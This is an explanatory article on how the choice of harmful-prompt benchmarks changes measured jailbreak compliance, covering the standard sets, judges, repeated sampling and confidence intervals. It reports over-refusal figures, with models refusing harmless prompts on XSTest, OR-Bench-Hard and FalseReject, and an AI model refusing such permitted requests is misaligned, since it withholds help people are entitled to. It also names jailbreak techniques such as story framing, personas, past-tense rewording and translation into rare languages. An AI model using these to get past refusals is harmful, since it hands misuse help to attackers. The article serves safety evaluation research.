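# How the choice of benchmark prompts changes measured jailbreak compliance

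## What does a jailbreak compliance rate measure?

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud, weapons or harassment. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer such a request anyway. It may be a role-play script that somebody wrote, a translation into a rare language, or a string of odd characters that a search program found. To test how reliably a model refuses, researchers send it a fixed set of harmful requests and calculate the compliance rate, which is the share of responses that provide what was requested.

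Papers on attacks and defences report jailbreak compliance rates, and leaderboards use them to rank models and attacks. A rate depends not only on the model but also on which requests are chosen, how they are sent, and what counts as an answer.

### From a request to a percentage

The measurement starts with a prompt set, a fixed collection of base prompts. A base prompt is a harmful request in its original wording, before any attack alters it. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) used 100 base prompts from two published sets, 60 from MaliciousInstruct and 40 from AdvBench. All 100 had drawn explicit refusals as direct requests (sent without any attack).

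Bin Safi then applied nine kinds of published attack to every base prompt, such as wrapping the request in a story, assigning the model a persona or moving the question into the past tense. This produced 900 inputs for the target model, the model whose behaviour the study measures. The target was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba.

Direct requests are worth sending even in a study of attacks, because they give a baseline. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 AdvBench requests to three open-weight models, both directly and through eight attacks. According to a judge that graded the content of the replies, Vicuna, an older chat model, answered 24% of the direct requests and 32% of those nested in a science-fiction story. The science-fiction attack therefore added about eight percentage points on Vicuna, compared with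 thirty on Llama 2, which answered none of the direct requests.

The target model answers under fixed settings, such as temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each next word. At zero, it always chooses the most likely one. Bin Safi used a temperature of 0.7, a limit of 700 tokens (word pieces) per answer, and a standing instruction to reason before answering. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), an open benchmark for attacks and defences, set the temperature to zero and the default length to 150 tokens. These settings can affect the result. When Bin Safi raised the temperature from 0 to 0.7, the share of direct requests that Qwen refused changed by 5 percentage points, on 60 prompts.

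Next, a judge labels each response. The judge can be a person, a rule that searches for apologetic phrases, or another language model. Chao and colleagues define a jailbreak as an input P for which JUDGE(LLM(P), G) is true, where G is the harmful goal, so success depends entirely on the judge's verdict. Under this definition, the judge compares the response with the original goal and ignores the wording of the attack, so a fluent story doesn't count unless it contains the harmful content. Bin Safi's reference judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each response three times as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish, and the majority label was used. Different judges make different errors, which matters when comparing two rates.

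The last step is an average:

rate = (1/n) × Σ J(Rᵢ, Pᵢ)

Here n is the number of responses, Rᵢ is the i-th response and Pᵢ is the base prompt behind it. J is 1 if the judge's label counts as a hit and 0 otherwise. Bin Safi's judge labeled 152 of the 900 responses as compliant, a rate of 16.9%. If J is instead 1 for every response that is not a refusal, the same responses give 468 hits and a rate of 52.0%.

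### Compliance, non-refusal and attack success

The larger figure is the non-refusal rate, the share of responses that are not refusals. It takes in evasive and partial answers, and garbled ones too. Ten invented responses make the difference easy to see. Suppose a researcher attacks five base prompts twice each and the judge returns these labels:

| Base prompt | First attempt | Second attempt |
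|---|---|---|
| A | refusal | refusal |
| B | refusal | compliance |
| C | evasion | refusal |
| D | compliance | refusal |
| E | refusal | evasion |

Six of the ten responses are refusals, two are evasions and two are compliances. The compliance rate is 2/10, or 20%, and the non-refusal rate is 4/10, or 40%. Both are accurate, but only the compliance rate measures how often the attacker got any of what they asked for.

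The gap can be far wider in real data. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. They first scored it by keyword matching, which counts a response as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. Keyword matching gave 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%), while grading the content with the judge gave 4 (2.7%). They found that 31 of Vicuna's 50 final responses merely translated the request back into English, and so contained neither a refusal nor any help.

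Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had met the same thing earlier. They tried to reproduce a published result of 43% against GPT-4 with Scots Gaelic translations and got output that was mostly vacuous or incoherent. Part of the explanation, on their evidence, is that jailbreaks which get past a model's safety training tend to make it less capable as well. Their remedy is a graded score in place of a yes or no:

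score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2

The judge sets "refused" to 1 or 0 and rates the other two terms on a five-point scale, which is then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, and so does a willing answer with nothing specific or convincing in it. The average score measures how useful the responses are on average, so a score of 0.2 does not mean that one response in five complied.

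The third quantity, the attack success rate (ASR), has a different denominator. It is the share of base prompts for which the judge finds that an attack obtained the harmful answer. If each base prompt gets exactly one response and J requires compliance, the ASR equals the compliance rate under that attack, which is probably why papers come to use the names interchangeably. But many attacks make several attempts, and a base prompt usually counts as a success if any attempt passes. In the table above, B and D each produced one compliant response, so the ASR is 2/5, or 40%, which matches the non-refusal rate only by coincidence. With a judge that also credits evasion, the ASR would be 80%. If both compliant responses had come from B, it would be 20% under the original judge.

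More attempts raise the ASR even when each attempt is no more likely to succeed. If each one succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. In Nguyen and colleagues' example, p is 1%, so the chance is 1% with one attempt and about 60% with 90. They also tested repeated sampling without any attack. Llama 2 had complied with none of the 50 AdvBench requests when it answered each once. They then sent it each request 100 times in the original wording, and a scoring model picked one reply per request for the judge. The ASR rose to 50%. By keyword matching it was 100%, though some of those replies were incoherent or off topic.

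*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that published comparisons can mislead when the methods get different numbers of attempts. In one comparison, a new method scored 89% and an established rival scored 31%. The researchers who ran it generated 392 responses per base prompt for the new method and submitted the best-scoring one to the judge, but they generated only one response per base prompt for the rival. Even a request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 responses about 98% of the time, so the gap is poor evidence that the new method is the stronger attack.

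### Why a rate of zero is not the goal

A program that refused every request would score 0% on all three measures but be useless. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, typically because they resemble harmful ones, and a low compliance rate means little unless we know how much over-refusal contributes to it. Chao and colleagues wrote a benign counterpart on the same topic for each of the 100 harmful requests in their benchmark. Vicuna refused 9% of the benign requests, and Llama 2 refused more than 60%. An attack in which a second language model keeps rewording the request succeeded on 69% of the harmful requests against Vicuna and on none against Llama 2. Some of Llama 2's apparent robustness may therefore come from a tendency to refuse requests on sensitive subjects whether or not they are harmful, although Chao and colleagues acknowledge that a few of the benign requests are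 borderline.

Defences can also make models refuse more safe prompts. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports on two defences that raised refusals on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that look unsafe, by 8.34 and 16.11 percentage points, while refusals of ordinary science, mathematics and coding questions stayed below 1%. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the classic over-refusal suites as close to saturated for the six recent models it covers. *RefusalBench* (2026) supplements its 141 prompts about biological research with 15 separate prompts that a well-aligned model should refuse, to check whether models refuse too little.

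*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) counts both direct and indirect refusals in its over-refusal rate. A reply that dodges the question can therefore count as a refusal when the request is harmless, even though the same kind of reply can count as a non-refusal when the request is harmful.

### The prompt set and the requests it stands for

Suppose a model complied with 20 of the 100 requests in a set. The 20% rate describes what happened on those requests, but people usually run such a test to learn about requests outside the set. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a clinical trial, where survival among the enrolled patients is of interest as evidence about patients who never took part. They distinguish the finite prompt set from the wider population of harmful requests it stands for. The measured rate is an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds, by the true standard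 of success, on a request from that population.

An estimate can be wrong because of sampling error or because the set of requests does not represent the population. If the 100 requests were a random sample, a rate of 20% would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and increasing the sample to 10,000 requests would reduce it to 0.4. But if the requests in the set tend to be easier or harder than those in the population, adding more of the same kind will not correct the bias.

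Random sampling would make a prompt set representative of a larger population of requests, but prompt sets are not built that way. According to Souly and colleagues, language models generate the prompts, people write them, or researchers pick them from earlier sets. It is also unclear which population a set should represent. It could be the harmful requests that users send to a deployed system, or everything that a company's usage policy forbids, and the same model might well have different compliance rates on the two. Chouldechova and colleagues find that studies often don't specify the population and go straight from a loose notion of safety to a list of prompts and a percentage.

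An earlier study used 160 requests written to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. It reported that models complied with between 31% and 52% of them when asked directly, and with more than 80% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the requests were innocuous, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case and clearly not in two, and that the other seven were borderline. Even if the study recorded the models' answers correctly, its rate was a poor measure of how often models comply with forbidden requests, because many of the requests were not clearly forbidden.

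That case is easy to diagnose because the prompts were obviously faulty. Differences are harder to diagnose when the prompts come from sets that many researchers know and reuse. Bin Safi split the 900 responses by the origin of the base prompt. The target model, the nine attacks, the settings and the judge were identical for both groups. The non-refusal rate was 58.1% for requests from MaliciousInstruct and 42.8% for requests from AdvBench. A prompt-set effect is a change in a measured rate that occurs because the prompt set changes and nothing else does.

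Bin Safi chose the AdvBench requests second, to fill in topics that had few requests, so neither group is a random sample of its source. Adjusting for topic shrinks the gap between the groups to 11.4 points (95% interval −1.4 to 25.0), which could be due to chance. Still, the overall rate of 52.0% depends on the mix of sources. If 40 requests had come from MaliciousInstruct and 60 from AdvBench, instead of the reverse, and the rate within each group had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been about 49%.

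## What is in the standard sets of harmful prompts?

AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, the two sets that Bin Safi combined, are canonical prompt sets, meaning published sets that many studies reuse. Both came out in 2023, and language models wrote their prompts. Four more canonical sets followed in 2024: HarmBench, StrongREJECT, SORRY-Bench and JBB-Behaviors, the prompt set in JailbreakBench. People played a much larger part in writing and choosing the prompts in those four.

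### Where the prompts came from

AdvBench appeared in July 2023 in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which describes an automated search for a single string of characters that defeats refusals of many different requests. Testing such an attack takes a large set of requests that models normally refuse. AdvBench supplied 500 "harmful behaviours", written as instructions, and 500 "harmful strings" for a separate test in which the model has to output an exact text. Jailbreak studies that cite AdvBench generally mean the instructions, of which Souly and colleagues count 520. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) reports that an uncensored version of Vicuna generated the set and that it has no harm categories. Its creators simply gathered things that most aligned models will not produce on a direct request, and did not want to open a debate about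 what a model should withhold.

MaliciousInstruct followed later that year. Xie and colleagues describe it as 100 prompts from a jailbroken ChatGPT, covering ten topics including theft, defamation, tax fraud and illegal drug use.

HarmBench came out in February 2024 as an attempt to end what *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes as fragmented and inconsistent safety testing. *HarmBench* (2024) reports 510 unique behaviours, all written by hand, after manual and automated checks to merge requests that differed only in phrasing. It treats rephrasing as part of an attack, not part of the test. The set includes standard requests, contextual requests set in a realistic situation, copyright requests for protected text, and multimodal requests involving images.

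Chao and colleagues designed JBB-Behaviors to be small enough for quick tests of new attacks. It has ten categories with ten requests each, chosen with reference to OpenAI's usage policies. Some categories, such as malware, were common in earlier sets, while others, such as government decision-making, were rare. Chao and colleagues checked that every request was distinct and that a model could fulfil it in text. Each request comes with the opening words of a compliant answer, which some attacks try to force the model to produce.

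For StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues compared the usage policies of five providers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepInfra) and settled on six categories of harm that all of them prohibit. They then pooled seven earlier collections, 1,311 prompts in total, and filtered them in five steps:

1. They dropped whole categories, such as lobbying and politics, in which models almost always answered.
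2. They removed near-duplicates. Working from the longest prompt to the shortest, they kept a prompt only if its embedding, a numerical representation of its meaning, was not too close to that of a prompt they had already kept.
3. They sent the remaining prompts to nine popular models and discarded those that the models readily answered.
4. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo sort the rest into the six categories.
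5. They read what was left and threw out prompts that were vague, ill-posed or unanswerable, or whose answers would be dangerous to publish.

Ninety-two prompts (7%) remained. Souly and colleagues added 221 new ones, some their own and some from language models, for a total of 313. They also required that a person with internet access be able to write a good answer to each prompt within an hour, which makes responses easier to grade and safer to publish.

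Xie and colleagues were more concerned with balance. They used GPT-4 to sort the prompts of ten earlier sets by topic, and found that fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes each came up roughly three times as often as self-harm. SORRY-Bench therefore has 44 narrow categories with ten prompts in each. Nine collectors could select and revise prompts from a bank of 3,656 older ones, and wrote new ones when a category ran short. The collection guidelines ruled out vague prompts and most prompts that a model could answer safely without refusing. A question about why humanity should not be eliminated fails the second criterion, because a model can answer it by defending the value of human life.

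The table puts the six sets side by side. The figures come from the papers that introduced them and from Xie and colleagues' catalogue.

| Set | Year | Prompts | Who or what wrote them | Harm categories | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2023 | 520 (500 in the original paper) | Uncensored Vicuna | None | All imperative |
| MaliciousInstruct | 2023 | 100 | Jailbroken ChatGPT | 10 | Not all imperative |
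| HarmBench | 2024 | 510 | People | 7, with 22 subcategories | Some requests come with a context or an image |
| StrongREJECT | 2024 | 313 | 221 new, from people and models; 92 from earlier sets | 6, with at least 50 prompts each | Questions and instructions |
| JBB-Behaviors | 2024 | 100 | 55 new; 45 from earlier sets | 10, with 10 prompts each | Request plus the start of a compliant answer |
| SORRY-Bench | 2024 | 440 | People, partly by revising earlier prompts | 44, with 10 prompts each | All imperative |

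Two sets with equal numbers of prompts per category can still differ, because their categories differ. Fraud and deception make up a tenth of JBB-Behaviors. In SORRY-Bench, fraud is one of 44 categories and makes up about 2% of the prompts, although financial crimes and false advertising have separate categories. A balanced set gives equal weight to each category its creators chose, and nobody has shown that users ask about those categories equally often.

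The wording column matters because models can respond differently to a question and an instruction with the same content. For SORRY-Bench, Xie and colleagues phrased all 440 base prompts as instructions so that wording would not vary with topic. They then produced 20 altered versions of each prompt, including questions, slang, misspellings, ciphers and translations, which added 8,800 prompts. A reported SORRY-Bench result may therefore cover only the base prompts or the altered ones as well.

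### How far the sets overlap

Chao and colleagues took 18 of the 100 requests in JBB-Behaviors from AdvBench. Those 18 are only about 3.5% of AdvBench's 520 prompts, so JBB-Behaviors leaves out most of AdvBench. Another 27 requests came from HarmBench and the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition whose prompts HarmBench later absorbed. The remaining 55 were original, although an earlier study on jailbreaks inspired many of their topics.

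StrongREJECT has 25 prompts from AdvBench and 12 from MaliciousInstruct. The collectors for SORRY-Bench (Xie et al.) worked from a bank of prompts that included AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, but they rewrote much of what they took. SORRY-Bench reports that 26 of its 440 prompts (5.9%) are identical to an older prompt.

They also looked for partial matches, using Jaccard similarity. If A and B are the sets of words in two prompts, then

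J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of words that the prompts share, divided by the number of different words in the two combined. Two ten-word prompts with nine words in common score 9/11, or 82%. For each SORRY-Bench prompt, Xie and colleagues recorded the score of its closest match among the older prompts. The average was 44.5%, and 75 prompts (17%) scored above 80%.

These figures probably understate the overlap in content. Jaccard similarity compares words, so two prompts that ask for the same thing in different words get a low score. The embeddings that Souly and colleagues used to remove duplicates are better suited to catching such pairs.

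The standard sets partly overlap. If a developer trained a model to refuse every prompt in AdvBench, that training would also help it refuse at least 18 of the requests in JBB-Behaviors and 25 of those in StrongREJECT. Good results on all three sets would therefore not be three independent pieces of evidence that the model is safe. Xie and colleagues warn that a similar problem could arise if developers include their set in training data, even by accident. But most of the prompts in the newer sets are new, so a compliance rate on AdvBench can't replace one on JBB-Behaviors.

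### What later researchers found wrong

Chao and colleagues created a new set in 2024 rather than simply reuse the older ones, which they said contained duplicated entries and requests that no model could fulfil. Souly and colleagues, who also created a set that year, reviewed the earlier ones in more detail and gave examples of their flaws.

In AdvBench, 24 of the 520 prompts ask for instructions for making a bomb, so a model that changed its behaviour on that one request could move its compliance rate by 4.6 percentage points. HarmfulQA is also repetitive. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) points out that 20 of its 1,920 prompts ask how to use cultural studies for various harmful purposes. AdvBench also has a prompt that treats eco-terrorism as terrorism against the environment, which suggests that the model that wrote it misinterpreted the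 word.

Some prompts cannot be answered. One prompt in a set of 390 asks whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" but lists no symptoms. Another set includes a request for classified information about nuclear weapons, which Souly and colleagues hope is not in any model's training data. The second prompt clearly has harmful intent, but a model that tries to comply can only make something up. Human-written prompts can have this fault too, since Souly and colleagues found problems in some sets that people wrote.

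Other prompts ask for things that are legal or harmless. MaliciousInstruct has one about marijuana edibles, which are legal in many places, and GPT-4 readily answers it. Beyer and colleagues criticize drug-related questions in AdvBench for the same reason.

When Souly and colleagues filtered older prompts for their own benchmark, they kept only 25 of AdvBench's 520 (5%) and 12 of MaliciousInstruct's 100. The rejected prompts were not all defective. The filter also removed sound prompts that resembled a longer one in any of the seven collections, and prompts that some models answered, however harmful they were.

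Researchers disagree about which requests a model should refuse. Souly and colleagues criticize older prompt sets for including requests that models answer without a jailbreak, such as one to review a lease agreement. Xie and colleagues deliberately included a request to draft a lease in SORRY-Bench, under its legal advice category, because some developers consider such advice too risky for a model to give. Of the more than 50 models they tested, only Gemini 1.5 Flash consistently refused requests in that category.

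SORRY-Bench has 20 categories of this kind, which contain 200 of its 440 prompts. Fifteen cover "potentially inappropriate topics" and five cover "potentially unqualified advice". Many of these prompts are harmful by most people's standards, such as requests for conspiracy theories or for content that promotes eating disorders, but one asks for ways to lower high blood pressure. Xie and colleagues argue that a detailed taxonomy lets each user of the benchmark ignore the categories they consider permissible. This is a fair defence of the results by category, but a less convincing one of the overall rate, which gives a prompt about a lease the same weight as one about a death threat.

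Beyer and colleagues would instead include only content that most or all developers consider harmful. This would make comparisons between companies fairer, because no model would lose points for answering something its developer allows. But the test would no longer cover areas where developers' policies differ, and a company that restricts medical advice would still need to know whether its model follows that rule.

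### How a set becomes canonical

Researchers who propose a new attack have to compare it with older ones, and the simplest way is to reuse the older papers' prompts. Each study that does so adds results for comparison, which gives the next team another reason to choose the same set. Beyer and colleagues note that even well-funded laboratories with large internal test sets still report results on public ones, so that others can relate those results to the academic literature.

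Researchers can adopt a benchmark quickly. Chao and colleagues list several papers that used JailbreakBench's prompts, judge instructions or archive of attacks within two months of its preliminary release. The team behind Google's Gemini 1.5 was among the users. Two months is hardly enough time to learn whether the benchmark's 100 requests resemble what malicious users ask for.

Reuse of a prompt set is evidence that researchers value a common test. They can compare two attacks on AdvBench, for example, even if nobody would send its prompts to a chatbot. But a hundred papers that use the same 520 prompts provide no more information than one paper does about how those prompts were chosen or about requests outside the set.

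None of the six sets is a sample of requests from real users. Chao and colleagues call their 100 requests "representative", but they mean that the requests cover a broad spectrum of misuse. Their paper has no data on how often each kind of misuse occurs.

Beyer and colleagues find the commonly used sets unrealistic in form as well. The prompts are mostly short, in English and limited to a single message, and many in AdvBench share the same structure. Beyer and colleagues suspect this narrowness helps explain why attacks as simple as translating a request or putting it in the past tense have worked, since these attacks depart from the pattern that models have learned to refuse. The explanation is plausible, but they do not test it.

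More realistic material exists, but researchers would need to select usable prompts from it. Beyer and colleagues suggest searching WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, for users who sought harmful information. Souly and colleagues discuss an older dataset of 38,961 exchanges in which crowdworkers tried to provoke models. It contains whole conversations instead of single questions, and nobody had filtered it for repetition, vagueness or answerability.

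StrongREJECT also leaves out some harmful requests deliberately. An ordinary person must be able to answer every prompt within an hour of searching, so the set excludes requests for rare expertise, where a model's help might matter most. Souly and colleagues also avoided questions with details of child abuse, torture and murder. These rules are sensible for a dataset that anyone can download, but they make a low compliance rate on StrongREJECT weak evidence about the most serious kinds of misuse.

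### Subsets under the name of the full set

Many studies that name a standard set use only part of it. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, used 50 of AdvBench's prompts, and Bin Safi used 40. Beyer and colleagues found evaluations that used only 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts from larger sets.

Some researchers test only part of a prompt set to save computation. With its default settings, the attack that came with AdvBench takes 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the model over an input) per prompt, or about 133 million for all 520 prompts and 13 million for 50. Other researchers cut a set down to focus on harder prompts or remove poor ones. Beyer and colleagues accept that small experiments can be informative, but they found that papers often document the selection badly or not at all.

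Two results reported on AdvBench can therefore come from very different prompts. If two teams each drew 50 of its 520 prompts at random, they would share only about five on average (50 × 50/520 ≈ 4.8). Teams also often choose prompts non-randomly. A team that removed duplicates first would keep at most one of the 24 bomb requests, whereas a random draw of 50 would contain two or three on average. Bin Safi's 40 prompts, chosen to fill gaps in topic coverage, also don't represent the other 480 well.

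A smaller sample also makes the measured rate less precise. Beyer and colleagues give the example of 75 successes on 150 prompts, a rate of 50% with a 95% confidence interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. With 25 successes on 50 prompts, the rate is still 50%, but the interval runs from about 36% to 64%. Both intervals account only for sampling error.

Even the size of the full set is not always clear. Beyer and colleagues list 400 harmful prompts in HarmBench, not 510, probably because they leave out the multimodal ones. In one experiment they use only the 300 that do not concern copyright, which can change the result, since *HarmBench* reports much lower attack success on copyright requests than on the others. StrongREJECT has 313 prompts in Souly and colleagues' paper but 346 in Xie and colleagues' catalogue, which may reflect an earlier version.

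Beyer and colleagues use the first 100 prompts of HarmBench in two other experiments. They state this, so anyone can repeat the selection, but the first 100 prompts may not resemble the rest.

Using fewer prompts saves one team money but can raise the total cost to the field. To compare a method fairly with a published result on 50 prompts, a later team must use the same 50, if the paper identifies them, or rerun all the older methods on a new selection. Beyer and colleagues recommend reporting results on the full set wherever possible. For teams that can't afford this, they want the creators of new datasets to publish a small fixed subset, so that those teams all use the same prompts.

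## How much does the rate move when only the prompts change?

Few researchers have set out to measure how the choice of prompts changes the compliance rate. Most of the usable evidence comes from tables that researchers compiled for another purpose, such as testing a defence, and only some of the rows differ in the prompts alone.

### MaliciousInstruct and AdvBench under the same nine attacks

The most direct comparison is still Bin Safi's split of the 900 Qwen responses by prompt source. The non-refusal rate was 58.1% for MaliciousInstruct (314 of 540 responses) and 42.8% for AdvBench (154 of 360), a gap of 15.4 points before rounding.

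The 900 responses are not independent, because nine come from each base prompt. If Qwen answers a request inside a story, it may well answer the same request in the past tense. Bin Safi therefore used a cluster bootstrap. Each of its 10,000 rounds drew 100 base prompts at random from the original 100, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, kept all nine responses to each, and recalculated the gap. The 95% interval runs from 8.2 to 22.6 points, so chance differences in which prompts ended up in each group are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

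The gap might come from the mix of topics in each set. Suppose a model fails to refuse 70% of fraud requests and 30% of weapons requests, whichever set they come from. Its non-refusal rate would be 60% on a set that is three-quarters fraud and 40% on a set that is one-quarter fraud. Standardisation removes this kind of gap by comparing the two sources within each topic, then averaging the results with the same topic weights for both.

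This adjustment reduced Bin Safi's gap to 11.4 points, so by that estimate topic explains about a quarter of the gap. The adjusted interval (−1.4 to 25.0) is nearly twice as wide as the original, probably because some topics have very few requests from one of the sources. It includes both zero and gaps much larger than 15 points.

Bin Safi repeated the test on 100 new AdvBench requests that Qwen had also refused when asked directly, using the same nine attacks and the same judge. About 43% or 44% of the responses were not refusals, close to the 42.8% for the first 40 requests. This makes it less likely that the first AdvBench result was due to which requests were chosen.

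The new requests also give a rough idea of the effect on compliance. The judge labelled 101 of 897 responses to them as compliant, or 11.3%, compared with 16.9% for the original mixture of MaliciousInstruct and AdvBench. If the first 40 AdvBench requests also had a compliance rate of 11.3%, the rate for MaliciousInstruct would have been about 20.6%. The gap would then be nine points instead of fifteen, but the MaliciousInstruct rate would still be almost double the AdvBench rate.

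Bin Safi also sent the original 900 inputs to two other small models, using the same judge. The non-refusal rate was 52.0% for Qwen, 28.4% for Google's Gemma 3 12B and about 26% for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. The compliance rates, in the same order, were 16.9%, 14.2% and 4.6%. Changing the source of the prompts moved the non-refusal rate less than changing the model did. Compliance changed by 5.6 points between the mixed set and AdvBench alone, which is more than the 2.7-point difference between Qwen and Gemma but less than the 12.3-point difference between Qwen and Phi.

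Qwen refused all 100 of the original requests when asked directly, so a test without attacks would have shown no gap. Two sets that give equal results on direct requests may still give different results under attack.

### Direct requests to six recent models

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* includes a table of how often six commercial models refuse direct requests from public prompt sets. Each model received each prompt once. Two judge models from other companies labelled the reply, which counted as a refusal only if both agreed. These are the results for the three harmful sets, with the number of prompts in brackets:

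| Model | StrongREJECT (313) | JailbreakBench (97) | HarmBench (191) | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.8% | 71.1% | 59.7% | 21.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.8% | 95.9% | 98.4% | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 82.1% | 70.1% | 71.2% | 12.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.4% | 91.8% | 94.2% | 5.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 92.8% | 91.6% | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.9% | 82.5% | 82.2% | 12.7 |

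The lowest and highest refusal rates, 59.7% and 98.4%, are both for HarmBench, one from Opus 5 and the other from Haiku 4.5, so the range mostly reflects the models and how their providers filter requests. The effect of the prompts is visible only within a row, where the model stays the same. Five of the six models refused StrongREJECT prompts most often, which fits how Souly and colleagues built the benchmark, since they discarded older prompts that popular models readily answered. The rates for JailbreakBench and HarmBench are closer together on most models, and neither is consistently lower.

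Most of the 21-point gap for Opus 5 comes from what counts as a refusal. Anthropic runs a separate classifier that can stop a request before or during the model's reply, and the table doesn't count those stopped requests as refusals. The classifier blocked 16.3% of the StrongREJECT prompts, 18.6% of JailbreakBench and 34.6% of HarmBench. Adding these to the refusals that Opus 5 wrote itself gives combined rates of 97.1%, 89.7% and 94.3%. The largest gap shrinks to 7.4 points, and the lowest rate is now on JailbreakBench instead of HarmBench. The combined rates are the right ones for judging whether a user would get an answer. The table's rates are better evidence of how the model itself responds, but only to the requests that reached it.

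OpenAI's policy filter may have a similar effect on GPT-5.6 sol, since it stopped 146 of the 7,664 prompts in the whole study. Each Gemini model had 38 or fewer blocked prompts, probably too few to explain Gemini 3 Flash's lower refusal rates on both JailbreakBench and HarmBench. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had no input blocks, so their gaps of 2.5 and 5.6 points are the easiest to interpret. They are also the smallest gaps in the table.

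These models refuse most harmful requests in every set, so their refusal rates have less room to differ there than on harmless prompts. Haiku 4.5 refused 1.6% of XSTest, 32.8% of OR-Bench-Hard and 45.2% of FalseReject, although the prompts in all three were labelled harmless. The judges and settings were the same, so the choice of prompts alone moved this model's over-refusal rate by more than 43 points. A large difference is unsurprising because OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject deliberately collect harmless prompts that models refuse, but it shows that the effect of prompt choice isn't limited to 10 or 15 points.

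### Seven models that comply with most direct requests

Open reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, often comply with harmful requests. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) tests a way of training them to refuse. For comparison, it also reports compliance before that training for five smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its answers) and two models from the s1 family. All seven answered at temperature zero, and several language models voted on whether each response complied.

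| Model | JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 74.0% | 65.8% | +8.2 |
| R1-7B | 78.0% | 73.5% | +4.5 |
| R1-8B | 74.0% | 78.0% | −4.0 |
| R1-14B | 71.0% | 78.9% | −7.9 |
| R1-32B | 73.0% | 81.2% | −8.2 |
| s1-3B | 90.0% | 84.4% | +5.6 |
| s1-14B | 91.0% | 87.2% | +3.8 |

Average compliance over the seven models is nearly the same on JailbreakBench (78.7%) and StrongREJECT (78.4%), but the rates for individual models differ by up to 8.2 points in either direction. Among the R1 models, compliance with StrongREJECT rises with model size, while compliance with JailbreakBench stays between 71% and 78%.

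Researchers therefore cannot make StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench results comparable by subtracting a fixed amount, such as eight points, from the StrongREJECT rate. A correction that works for R1-32B would double the error for R1-1.5B.

Safety training can also change which benchmark gives the higher compliance rate. The researchers trained R1-14B on several datasets of about 1,000 examples. After training on DirectRefusal, which replaces the model's reasoning with a short statement that it should not answer, the model complied with 9% of JailbreakBench prompts and 11.5% of StrongREJECT prompts. After training on STAR-1, a curated set of safety examples, it complied with 12% and 4.8%. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they give no more support for a fixed correction between the benchmarks than the results from models without this training.

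With the paper's proposed training method, R1-14B complied with 0% of JailbreakBench and 0.6% of StrongREJECT. The gap almost disappeared because both rates are near zero. *Safety in Batches?* (2026) found the same with other models and a different judge, a majority vote of three open models built to detect harmful content. Without an attack, success rates were between 0% and 2% (two prompts) on JailbreakBench and between 0% and 0.6% on StrongREJECT. Results this low can't show whether one set is harder than the other, because the models refuse almost every prompt in both.

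### A ten-point gap on 100 prompts

F41LUR3-F1R57 ("Failure First"), a project that collects and grades jailbreak results, published a small comparison that has not been peer reviewed. It shows how little a typical sample can establish. The project tested Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, and used one language model to grade all the responses.

| Prompts from | Number | Compliance | Compliance or partial compliance | Refusal |
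|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 100 | 23% | 27% | 62% |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 13% | 18% | 71% |
| StrongREJECT | 50 | 10% | 22% | 60% |

HarmBench appears to get ten points more compliance than JailbreakBench. A standard approximation for the 95% interval around a difference between two rates is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of prompts. Here the square root is √(0.23 × 0.77/100 + 0.13 × 0.87/100), or about 0.054. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 10.6 points, so the interval runs from −0.6 to 20.6. The two sets might produce the same compliance rate in the long run, or HarmBench's might be 20 points higher.

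The 13-point gap between HarmBench and StrongREJECT looks better supported, with an interval of 1.3 to 24.7 points. But the StrongREJECT rate is based on five compliant responses, too few for the approximation behind the interval to be reliable. This gap is also the largest of the three, and the largest gap in a table tends to be exaggerated by chance.

These intervals matter only for claims about HarmBench-style and JailbreakBench-style requests in general, not for the count of tested prompts that Llama 3.2 answered.

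If the true rates were 23% and 13%, a researcher would need roughly 230 prompts from each set to have an 80% chance of getting an interval that excludes zero. JailbreakBench has only 100 harmful prompts, so the researcher would have to write more. Alternatively, comparing those 100 with 400 HarmBench prompts would narrow the interval to about 2 to 18 points at the same two rates.

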